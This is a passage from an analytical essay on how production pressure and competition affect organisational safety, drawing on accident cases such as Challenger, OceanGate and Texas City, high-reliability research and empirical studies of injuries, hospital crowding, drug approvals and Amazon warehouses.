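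### Calculation or habit?

Vaughan argued instead that people can come to see a danger as normal, as she believed NASA's engineers and managers did before the Challenger launch. In her 1998 article she reviewed the evidence that organisations weigh the pros and cons before breaking rules, and found it weak. One researcher had examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing in only two. This is a real problem for the view that leaders calculate, although public bodies may have less to weigh because they have no shareholders to enrich. In surveys using invented scenarios, the threat of punishment deterred some managers in some situations. But Vaughan objected that the researchers had told participants that the act was illegal and what the consequences for them might be, which managers seldom know so clearly at work.

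If leaders knowingly trade safety for gain, they should describe a danger more frankly in private than they do to customers or regulators at the same time. If the danger has come to seem normal to them, their private and public assessments should roughly agree, and people should set out their reasons for accepting the risk in ordinary paperwork. Missing documents prove little either way, because leaders who knowingly take a risk may avoid writing about it. OceanGate's maintenance records listed 12 incident reports, but the company could not find any of them for the investigators.

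One would also expect people who believe a danger is normal to be willing to face it themselves, and people who knowingly trade safety for gain to leave it to others. OceanGate had examples of both. Nissen testified that he had told Rush "I'm not getting in it", according to AP's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, and Rush kept diving. This test is less useful in most industries, because few chief executives would work on an oil rig or live beside a refinery, however safe they thought it was.

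The practical disagreement is about penalties. A larger L deters people only in proportion to p, the chance of disaster as they estimate it. If the true chance is 1 in 100 and a manager sincerely believes it is 1 in 100,000, the penalty has to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect. The fines in the two-firm game worked because both firms knew the odds. When people don't know the odds, an independent test that corrects their estimate of p should reduce risk-taking more than a heavier fine would.

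Scholz (1997), who helped to name the amoral calculator, reported that safety improved at American workplaces after OSHA penalised them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. This fits poorly with the calculator model, which implies that larger fines should work better. Perhaps even a small fine makes managers look at a hazard they had stopped noticing. But a finding about routine workplace fines can't show how the prospect of prison or personal ruin would affect leaders' decisions, particularly decisions about whether to risk a rare disaster.

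To tell whether leaders calculated the risk or took it out of habit, investigators would need to know what they believed before the accident. Dated estimates of the danger would help, along with evidence of who had read them and what those people were telling customers that week. Pay contracts, insurance policies and share sales would show how much of the loss the leaders expected to bear. If a leader cancelled a test and somebody recorded the reason, that would also help, because cancelling it for fear of the result suggests more awareness of the danger than cancelling it to save money. Investigators would also need such records from companies that had no accident.

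Some of these records exist for OceanGate's first hull. Senior staff already knew about the crack in June 2019, when the company blamed the ship operator in a letter to customers, so the letter is good evidence of deliberate concealment. For the second hull, the most useful evidence would be proof that somebody had shown Rush the strain readings plotted against depth before he dived again.

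## The view that organisations can keep their margins under pressure

At OceanGate, people who tried to stop a dive lost their jobs. On American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, any sailor on the flight deck who saw a danger, even the lowest-ranking, had a duty to halt flying without first asking a superior. Officers often congratulated him in public if he was right, and did not punish him if he was wrong. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described this rule in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* after sailing with the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*.

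They belonged to a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studied organisations which seemed likely to have disasters but rarely did. Besides the carriers, the group chose the federal air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the group. The researchers accepted that such organisations work under heavy pressure, but argued that good organisation can still keep the work safe.

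### What keeps a flight deck safe

Aircraft on a carrier take off and land on a short runway that moves with the sea, while crews refuel other aircraft nearby with the engines running. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover had one benefit, because the ship never stopped training people and young officers kept questioning old routines. By Vaughan's account, newcomers at NASA tended to defer instead.

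On an aircraft carrier, steel cables stop each landing aircraft, and sailors must set the four machines that control the cables to suit its weight. If a setting is too heavy, the aircraft's hook may tear off, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the machines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

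This record is much better evidence than the shuttle's 24 safe flights. For the shuttle, the upper limit on the chance of disaster was 12 per cent per flight. The same calculation gives an upper limit here of about three lost aircraft per million settings. However, the record covers only one task, and the Navy did not document errors that people corrected in time, so it is hard to tell how often the cross-checks saved an aircraft.

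The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but officers planned each day's flying by arguing with one another, and each resisted demands that would make his own unit less safe. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later look back at the research, Roberts writes that decisions pass to the people with the most expertise, whatever their rank, in emergencies and busy periods, and return to the hierarchy when work is routine. At Thiokol, on the evening before the Challenger launch, four managers instead took the decision away from the engineers who knew the seals best.

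Spare capacity also protected the carriers. Units normally worked below their limit so that they could take over each other's jobs, and most officers could do several jobs besides their own. Someone looking for savings might well see this as waste.

Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and colleagues later described a general habit behind such practices, which they called preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a small lapse as a possible sign of wider trouble even if nothing bad follows, which is the opposite of normalisation of deviance.

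It is less clear which practices an organisation needs. In *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, Bourrier (1996) found that one plant employed about 100 people in a planning centre that mediated between operators and maintenance crews, while the other had 37 planners and left the two groups to argue directly. Bourrier had also studied a French plant with an impressive safety record where managers acknowledged workers' skills only tacitly, by leaving gaps in the written procedures for the workers to fill.

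Most of these studies cover organisations that the researchers already considered reliable, as Roberts acknowledges. Studying only reliable organisations can't show that their practices made them reliable, because organisations that had disasters may have used the same practices.

### Who can stop the work?

Staff at Diablo Canyon could stop work too. In *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, La Porte and Thomas (1993) reported that radiation protection staff were expected to halt refuelling if they saw a dangerous practice. Each of the plant's two reactors earned about $2.4 million a day at full power, or $100,000 an hour, so a halt that delayed the restart could be very expensive.

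Suppose that a two-hour halt costs $200,000 and the accident it might prevent would cost $1 billion. Stopping is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of preventing the accident is better than 1 in 5,000, so nearly all sensible halts would turn out to be unnecessary. If managers punish false alarms, staff will wait until they are almost sure, which is far too late. The right to stop work is therefore of little use without the Navy's promise not to punish people who use it mistakenly.

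People can fail to speak up even when it is their duty. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship and sank it. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) noted in its newsletter in 2003 that a sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their job descriptions required them to. The writer thought the submarine had lost its culture of reliability within hours.

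Diablo Canyon relied on its organisational structure as well as on individual courage. About 125 people on site worked in safety, quality and regulatory units, out of a production workforce of 1,100. Some of these units reported to the plant's managers, but others reported to company offices in San Francisco, 200 miles away, which made it harder for a plant manager to suppress bad news. The units also competed to find errors. But the inspectors were employed by the company that owned the plant, so, like NASA's safety staff before Challenger, they were not fully independent of the organisation they checked.

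The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept two inspectors at the plant who could delay a restart. Two people could not find every fault, so the NRC punished a problem more severely if its own inspectors found it before the plant reported it. In one case it fined the plant for a small error in an appendix to an engineering drawing filed seven years earlier and made the plant check all its drawings. La Porte and Thomas found that the plant had gone well beyond what the rules required. A manager in the radiation unit would hand visiting inspectors a list of the unit's four or five worst problems and ask whether the solutions were working.

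These field studies show how stop-work rights and independent checks operate, but they did not measure how often people stopped work or how many accidents these measures prevented. Confidence in the measures therefore depends largely on the reasoning behind them.

### When does safety pay?

Diablo Canyon's shareholder-owned operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had about 140 to 150 quality and safety posts, including those in San Francisco. At an estimated $100,000 each, they cost at most $15 million a year, or about six days' revenue from one reactor. These staff roughly paid for themselves if they prevented one week's shutdown each year.

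A careful firm may also keep its customers' trust, avoid lawsuits and pay less for insurance. Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX show how expensive carelessness can be. On this view, competition could even encourage caution. Some AI developers similarly claim that they can lead by example.

Customers can reward careful firms only if they can tell which firms are careful. PG&E's customers could not judge its radiation procedures or choose another electricity supplier, so the pressure on the company came mainly from regulators and the prospect of losing revenue in a shutdown.

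Victims and courts must also be able to trace harm to the firm that caused it. Investigators can usually identify the airline and the aircraft in a crash within hours. A cancer that appears 20 years after someone worked near a reactor is much harder to attribute. The NRC therefore limited each worker's dose to 5 rem per year, and plant staff checked badges that recorded exposure. This made excessive exposure costly for the plant long before anyone fell ill.

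A possible loss also deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay, because limited liability caps what its owners can lose. Insurance can help by replacing a rare, ruinous loss with a regular premium. If the manager saves $100,000 by skipping a check but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 billion loss, an insurer that covers the whole loss and knows about the skipped check should charge about $500,000 more. The manager would then learn immediately that skipping the check costs more than it saves, which ten years without an accident could not show. But if the policy pays only the first $500 million and the firm has nothing else to lose, the fair extra charge falls to $50,000, and skipping the check is profitable again. The insurer must also be able to see what the firm does, because charging careful and careless firms the same weakens their reason to be careful.

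Such arguments show when safety should be profitable, but statistics are needed to measure how strongly markets reward it. Diablo Canyon is an encouraging example, though La Porte and Thomas warned that the plant was not meant to represent the nuclear power industry.

### Are some accidents normal?

Charles Perrow doubted that good management could make every system safe. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he argued that two features make some systems especially dangerous. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads rapidly to others. In a system with both, small failures will eventually combine into an accident faster than staff can work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents normal because they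 follow from the system's design, even when staff are careful.

Adding defences can make matters worse because each one adds complexity and may encourage people to take more risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

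If Perrow was right, the industries he classed as complex and tightly coupled should have more accidents than others. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues found in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that they often did not. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow had admitted that he might have judged some industries loosely coupled partly because they had few accidents, which would make his argument circular.

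Perrow could reply that an accident may be inevitable and still very rare. This test would then not refute the theory, but the theory would be less useful to a manager who needs to know whether to expect an accident once in a hundred years or once in a million.

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow's supporters can read them as proof of luck, and the Berkeley group's supporters can read them as proof that the defences worked. The disagreement is about how strong the last defence was. To use invented numbers, suppose that only one defence remained in each of 30 near-accidents. If that defence failed one time in ten, the chance of avoiding a detonation in all 30 would be only 4 per cent. The chance would rise to 74 per cent if it failed one time in a hundred, and to 97 per cent if it failed one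 time in a thousand. A record without a detonation is therefore good evidence against a very weak last defence, but it can't distinguish well between a fairly reliable defence and an excellent one. Engineers would have to test the defence itself to tell which it was.

### Controlling the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues think both sides misclassified the systems they studied. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Rochlin and colleagues had similarly observed that controllers deliberately stayed far from the limit by following rules such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. This safety margin is visible on a radar screen, as Rasmussen wanted margins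 to be.

Dulac and colleagues also criticise the definition of high reliability. Roberts had proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A plant that could fail at any second would pass that test in a single day. They add that landing on an aircraft carrier has a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. Accidents per landing or per hour would be a better measure.

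Stop-work rights also suit some systems better than others. On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor may call off a landing but may not order one, and the aircraft can usually go round again. In a tightly coupled system, one person acting alone can disrupt work elsewhere. Bourrier notes that nuclear plants never shut down completely, because some cooling must always remain available. Workers there who have the right to stop work must also know clearly what has to keep running.

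Leveson's main objection is that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. The Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft, crashed although neither its legs nor its software had failed. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal that the craft had landed, and the software responded as intended by turning off the engines. Back-up legs and a second copy of the software would not have helped.

Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first decide what must never happen and turn that into a limit, such as keeping the lander's engines on until it reaches the ground. They then identify who or what must enforce the limit, from engineers and managers to regulators and lawmakers, and what information each needs. An accident means this control was inadequate, even if no part broke.

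The water contamination accident at Walkerton, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven, shows how Leveson's approach differs from checking each part of a system. The authorities had earlier closed a government laboratory that tested the water. Private laboratories took over the work, but nobody required them to report bacterial contamination to the relevant ministries. A laboratory could therefore test every sample correctly while the officials responsible for oversight knew nothing of the danger. In Leveson's view, the remedy is to restore the flow of information, because more careful testing alone would not have alerted those officials.

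Dulac and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pressure in their model of the Columbia accident, in which budget cuts and launch schedules reduce safety work. No accident follows immediately, so managers become more confident and cut further. Among other solutions, they propose that an outside body enforce standards that the organisation can't relax when short of time or money. This is a plausible way to break the cycle, but the Walkerton and Columbia analyses both explain accidents that had already happened. We can't tell from them how many accidents the method would prevent, or whether an outside body would resist the same political pressure.

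### Could organisations with less money and more rivals do it?

The aircraft carriers and air traffic control belonged to the government and did not compete for customers. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had rarely lacked money for safety before the researchers arrived, and engineers with a good technical case could usually get what they asked for. So these organisations may have kept their safety margins because they could afford them.

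Dulac and colleagues go further, saying that carriers in peacetime had no conflict between safety and other goals because they could delay flying in bad weather. This is too strong, since carriers crowded their decks with as many aircraft as possible to be ready for combat, even though fewer aircraft would have been safer to move around.

There is better evidence that money mattered. To save money, the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training, and the crew had to finish it during a demanding exercise at sea. The crew succeeded, but Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment. They also described the Navy as reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready until the situation was very dangerous. They suggested that an unusually difficult exercise may have contributed to the grounding of the *Enterprise* on a rock off San Diego. The people aboard had the training and habits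 that the researchers admired, but these did not fully make up for the lost time.

Diablo Canyon faced heavy pressure for output because, under an agreement with California's regulators, PG&E earned more when the plant produced more electricity. During the study, staff cut one refuelling shutdown from about 90 days to almost 70, which was worth some $40 million, and finished the next in 58. The plant is therefore good evidence that an organisation can work quickly without neglecting safety when it has plenty of money for both. It is much weaker evidence about an organisation that has to work quickly on a shrinking budget.

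Airlines are a harder test of this view because they have rivals and narrow budgets. The psychologist James Reason reported in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident in 1995 varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines. He attributed most of the difference to safety culture, because airlines fly similar aircraft and train their crews to similar standards. But airlines also differ in wealth and in the countries they serve, and fatal crashes are so rare that luck must explain some of the variation.

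British Airways offers more direct evidence. It required flight crews to report safety problems and promised not to discipline them unless they had taken risks that no reasonably prudent employee would take. Reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, but the number in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. If crews had only become more willing to report, serious reports should have increased too, so the fall suggests that flying had become safer. However, the figures come from the airline's own system, and ruling out other causes would require a comparison with similar airlines that had no such scheme.

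Separating the people who collect reports from those who punish mistakes also seems to help. NASA runs a reporting system for American aviation, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot sends NASA a report within ten days. Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. The increase shows that people will report their own mistakes when they feel protected, but it doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

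PG&E's later record is less reassuring. Legal Planet's *Multiple Failures Exposed Diablo Canyon to Higher Risk* (2011) criticised the plant for failing to notice a fault in its safety equipment for 18 months. The article also criticised the inaction of an independent safety committee, which regulators had set up because they feared that paying PG&E for output would lead it to push the plant too hard. Roberts also lists the explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, among recent reliability failures. The Berkeley group had studied a plant with federal inspectors on site, and the plant's habits did not necessarily extend to the rest of the company.

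## Do organisations under more pressure to produce cause more harm?

PG&E ran a nuclear plant safely under heavy demand for output, but one of its gas pipelines exploded. Individual cases like these can support either side of the argument about production pressure, so settling it requires comparing many organisations, including those where nothing went wrong.

### What accident reports leave out

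Accident reports can't provide these comparisons, because investigators study only organisations that have had accidents. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 oil depots work to tight deadlines, and that 1 per cent of depots have a serious accident, whether or not their deadlines are tight. Investigators would examine ten accidents and find tight deadlines at about eight of them, even though the deadlines did no harm. If tight deadlines doubled the risk, the proportion would rise only to about nine in ten, a difference that readers of the reports could hardly detect.

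Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than uninformed readers did. The effect remained even when he asked people to answer as if they had not known the ending.

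Injury statistics largely avoid this bias, because the clerk who records a broken wrist doesn't have to judge whether a deadline caused it.

### Profit forecasts and debt

Analysts forecast the profits of publicly traded companies, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast. eBay's shares once fell 22 per cent after it missed by one cent a share. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, assumed that companies that met a forecast exactly, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, were the most likely to have strained to reach it. They compared injuries at these companies with injuries at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them by more.

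Caskey and Ozel studied 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About one worker in 24 was hurt at companies that just met their earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at roughly 12 per cent in a summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Among the companies that just met their forecasts, injuries rose with output per employee and with cuts to the part of the budget that includes training and supervision. The gap was smaller where unions were strong, where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more, and where companies depended on government contracts that they could lose over a poor safety record.

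Caskey and Ozel did not observe pressure directly. Some companies land within two cents of a forecast by luck, and some that strained to meet one narrowly missed and were put in the comparison group. Both errors would tend to hide a real effect. But a badly run company might both narrowly beat its forecasts and injure more people, which would exaggerate the effect.

Later studies also mostly suggest that organisations under more pressure cause more harm. Workplaces that managers can easily reach from headquarters normally break fewer safety rules, but UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which they broke more than harder-to-reach ones when managers were struggling to meet a profit forecast. When private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market, safety improved over the next two years. Less pressure from the stock market could explain this, but the new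 owners also wanted a clean safety record to show future buyers.

Analysts' forecasts can put workers at risk, but analysts may also protect workers by watching a company closely. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety when more analysts join a conference call.

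Debt is another source of pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, followed the same workplaces over several years between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 per cent of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6 per cent higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5 per cent higher.

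A company in trouble might borrow more and also neglect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for changes in cash that had nothing to do with safety. They examined a temporary tax cut on foreign profits in 2004, the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, and swings in the oil price that gave oil companies more or less to spend on their other businesses. Injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. In each case, a fairly typical change in cash flow altered injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 per cent.

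None of these three tests is strong by itself. The companies that the credit crisis hit hardest already differed from the comparison group, the oil test covered only 19 companies with oil businesses, and the effect of the tax cut was no longer statistically significant in one analysis that compared workplaces within the same industry. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the study's sample was small and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

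Being short of money is not quite the same as being told to save it, and the second is closer to what people usually mean by pressure. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain the right to intervene. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the cost cutting that lenders then impose to worse safety for ordinary employees.

### When metal prices rise

Across whole economies, workplace injuries tend to rise in booms, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of money made work more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses American metal mines to explain why. When the price of copper rises, a copper mine has more to spend on new equipment, but each hour of training or repairs also costs it more in lost copper revenue.

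The researchers combined world prices for 16 metals with mines' own quarterly reports from 1983 to 2015. After a 1 per cent rise in the price of its metal, a mine had 0.15 per cent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. If the same relationship holds for larger changes, a 50 per cent price rise would raise the injury rate by roughly 6 per cent. For each 1 per cent rise in price, government inspectors on routine visits found 0.13 per cent more violations of safety rules, and 0.05 per cent more violations that they attributed to serious negligence by the employer.

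This is the most convincing of the studies of workplace injuries, because no American mine is large enough to set the world price, so bad management at one mine can't cause a copper boom. Future prices had no relationship with current injuries, which makes coincidence less likely. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also rose. New recruits explain part of the increase, but injuries also rose among people who had worked at the mine for more than six months.

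Charles and colleagues also separated the effect of having more money from the effect of a stronger incentive to produce. Some companies own mines for different metals. If the price of silver rises, a gold mine with the same owner may receive some of the extra cash, but its own gold is worth no more than before. Injuries at such mines fell slightly, by 0.021 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the prices of the other mines' metals. More money therefore seems to make mines safer, but when the price of a mine's own metal rises, the incentive to produce more outweighs this effect.

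A high price gives mines an opportunity to earn more, but the researchers did not measure whether managers demanded more from their crews. Mines did increase total working hours by 0.33 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, so they were asking for more work overall.

### Crowded hospital wards

Hospitals can't turn emergency patients away, so their workload rises when many arrive at once. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) studied 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, such as stroke, heart attack or pneumonia, at 83 German hospitals. For each day of a patient's first week, the study recorded the highest occupancy the patient's department had reached so far.

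Crowding had no clear effect on deaths until a department was about 92.5 per cent full, but above that level deaths rose steeply. Of the 14,321 patients who experienced crowding above that level, 541 died in their first week. The researchers estimated that 78 of these deaths, or one in seven, would not have happened if crowding had stayed below that level.

Kuntz and colleagues think hospitals cope at first by using up their safety margin. Managers fill the spare beds, ask for overtime, bring in temporary nurses and cancel planned operations. Staff work harder and put the sickest patients first. When these measures run out, doctors and nurses start to cut corners even with very ill patients, and stress makes mistakes more likely. The estimates suggest that 1 per cent more capacity would have prevented 21 of the 78 deaths.

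Crowding can look more dangerous than it is because doctors on full wards send the healthiest patients home early. Those who remain are sicker and more likely to die even if their care is just as good. The researchers corrected for this in two ways and found almost the same threshold each time, though it could plausibly lie anywhere between 89 and 96 per cent. They had no reliable count of usable beds, so they treated each department's busiest night as its full capacity. A manager therefore can't apply the 92.5 per cent figure directly to the number of beds on a ward.

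Other hospital studies have produced mixed results. Kuntz and colleagues cite a study of heart and chest surgery patients at an American hospital, which found that staff fatigue affected deaths but found no significant effect of bed occupancy. They argue that researchers who look for a steady increase can miss an effect that begins only when wards are nearly full. Stanford Health Care lists a study of four hospitals that gives this some support. Heavier workloads went with more harm to patients at the one hospital that was overfull for much of the year, while results at the other three were mostly not significant. However, four hospitals are too few to establish that there is a threshold. In Switzerland, researchers at the University of Basel found that smaller hospitals reach their limit much earlier, as Niggli reports in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*.

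### Drug approvals before the holidays

Pressure can also affect people whose job is to be careful, such as the regulators who judge whether a new drug is safe, and in what dose, before a company can sell it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that American regulators gave 15 per cent of their approvals in December, nearly twice the share they would have given if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and in the week before major holidays, Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia.

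No rule seems to require regulators to approve more drugs in December. They have targets for how many days each application should take, and the American agency reports its approvals for a financial year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think the staff want to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of harmful effects than other drugs for the same diseases approved in the same year. The difference was larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December.

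The researchers found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest, which suggests that regulators were not saving difficult drugs for the end of the year. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications to fall due then either. Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but the result held when the researchers allowed for this in the American data.

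They estimate that hurried approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. That figure is much less reliable than the finding it is based on, because it assumes that a slower review would have prevented every additional reported death. The researchers also could not count the patients who benefited from lenient approvals. The evidence about formal deadlines is even weaker. An earlier team found more safety problems among drugs approved just before official American deadlines, but later researchers challenged that result.

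### Amazon's studies of its own warehouses

An employer can test the effect of pressure more directly than an economist can, by changing the pace of work and counting injuries. Amazon's attempts to study this effect became public in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023.

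During the Covid-19 pandemic, Amazon gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed its speed requirements. An internal team, Project Soteria, found that both changes lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. According to documents described in ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, leaders refused because keeping them might "negatively impact" productivity. In 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, estimated that a worker could pick items off shelves 1,940 times in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a back injury rose. The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* reports that Amazon never enforced that limit because of its possible effect on "customer experience".

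Amazon replied that its own economists had found Project Soteria's methods flawed, and that a trial of forced breaks under Project Elderwand had not worked. It also pointed out that its deliveries had got faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recorded injury rate had fallen by 28 per cent. A judge in Washington state had heard six weeks of evidence, including criticism of Project Soteria, and had ruled that the state had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous. The decision survived an appeal. Later in December 2024 the US Labor Department announced that it had settled federal cases about strain injuries, with Amazon agreeing to company-wide measures and a $145,000 penalty.

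The fall in injuries as deliveries got faster can't show whether working faster causes injuries. Amazon says deliveries got faster because it moved goods closer to customers, so warehouse staff may not have been working any faster. Project Soteria addressed the right question, but much else changed in warehouses during the pandemic, and people who take more time off have fewer hours in which to get hurt. Amazon could answer the question by relaxing its speed requirements at some warehouses, chosen at random, and publishing the injury rates.

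The documents are better evidence about how the company made its decisions. If the committee's account is right, the company's own researchers warned its leaders, who rejected the remedy because of how it would affect output.

### Why a low injury rate can hide a high risk of disaster

The workplace studies mostly count strains, falls and cuts. A workplace with few such injuries can still be at risk of an explosion, as BP's refinery at Texas City was.

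On 23 March 2005 workers restarting part of a BP refinery overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. A gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not go off. The liquid escaped through a vent and its vapour caught fire, killing 15 people. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, partly blamed a decision to leave a worn valve in place because of pressure to cut costs. In 2004 the refinery had reported its lowest injury rate ever, although three workers died there that year. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control.

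Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year. Managers hand out better gloves and repair the stairs, and injuries fall to ten. To pay for this, they put off replacing gauges and valves, and the chance of an explosion rises from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 50. Judged by its injuries, the refinery now looks twice as safe, but an explosion is 20 times more likely. In 49 years out of 50 there will be no explosion, so the injury figures won't show the added risk. Injury rates can be misleading for whole industries too. Charles and colleagues point out that, per worker, American mining has fewer non-fatal injuries than the average private employer but nearly three times as many deaths.

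It would be very hard to measure directly how pressure affects the risk of disaster. If a refinery under little pressure had a disaster on average once every 1,000 years, and pressure doubled the risk, researchers would need nearly 70 disasters to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 150 refineries, half of them under pressure, it would take about 300 years for that many disasters to occur.

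Some evidence comes from airlines, because they operate many flights and investigators examine every crash. Two studies that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, from 1990 and 1997, found that serious accidents were more likely at airlines with lower profit margins. Another found more deaths at Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt. These results concern money more than demands for output, and poor management could partly explain both the financial problems and the accidents. They make it plausible that financial pressure raises the risk of rare disasters as well as everyday injuries, but they do not establish by how much.

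### Does the harm grow gradually or begin at a threshold?

There is good evidence that pressure to produce increases everyday injuries, typically by 5 to 15 per cent. Most of these studies can't show whether injuries rise steadily with pressure or jump at some threshold. Caskey and Ozel compared groups of companies and had no graded measure of pressure, so they couldn't look for a jump. Cohn and Wardlaw assumed a steady relationship between injuries and debt, Charles and colleagues assumed one between injuries and prices, and neither team tested for a threshold.

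The German hospital study tested for a threshold and found that a line with a single bend fitted the deaths significantly better than a straight line. Crowding below the threshold may not be completely safe, though, because deaths rose slightly with crowding there too when the researchers followed patients for two weeks instead of one. The 1997 airline study also found a kind of threshold, since debt seemed to affect accidents only at airlines that owed more than they owned.

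The smooth increase in injuries in the mining data could also come from sharp limits at individual mines. If 100 mines each coped well until demand reached a certain level, different at every mine, and then suddenly became dangerous, a rising metal price would push a few more mines past their limits each month. The average injury rate would climb smoothly although no single mine had changed gradually.

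A manager who has taken on more work several times without any harm can learn something from that about the next increase if harm grows gradually, but may learn nothing if there is a threshold. A single hospital department also has too few deaths to find its own threshold from them. Its managers could instead count how often they run out of temporary nurses or of operations to cancel, because on Kuntz and colleagues' account these reserves run out before patients start to die.

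## Does competition lower safety or raise it?

A copper mine can sell everything it digs at the world price. The mining data therefore show what happens when output becomes more valuable, but not what happens when a rival threatens to take a company's customers. Economists disagree about whether that threat makes companies more or less safe. Rivals reduce a company's profits and make delay more expensive, so it may spend less on safety. But customers can leave a dangerous company only if they have another to go to, so rivals may also make it more careful.

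The effect of competition on safety depends largely on whether customers can see how safe a company is. In an invented example, the government sets the price of a treatment, a hospital makes £1,000 on each patient, and better nursing would cost it £200,000 a year. The nursing pays for itself if it attracts 200 more patients a year, but it attracts nobody if patients have nowhere else to go or can't tell good nursing from bad. If hospitals set their own prices and this one treats 1,000 patients a year, it would have to charge each patient £200 more to cover the better nursing. Buyers who can see the price but not the nursing may then go elsewhere, so the hospital could lose business by being safer.

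Customers may even prefer the less careful company if the harm falls on somebody else.

### Garages that test car exhausts

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the fumes. A garage that fails a car risks losing the driver's repair and servicing work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less.

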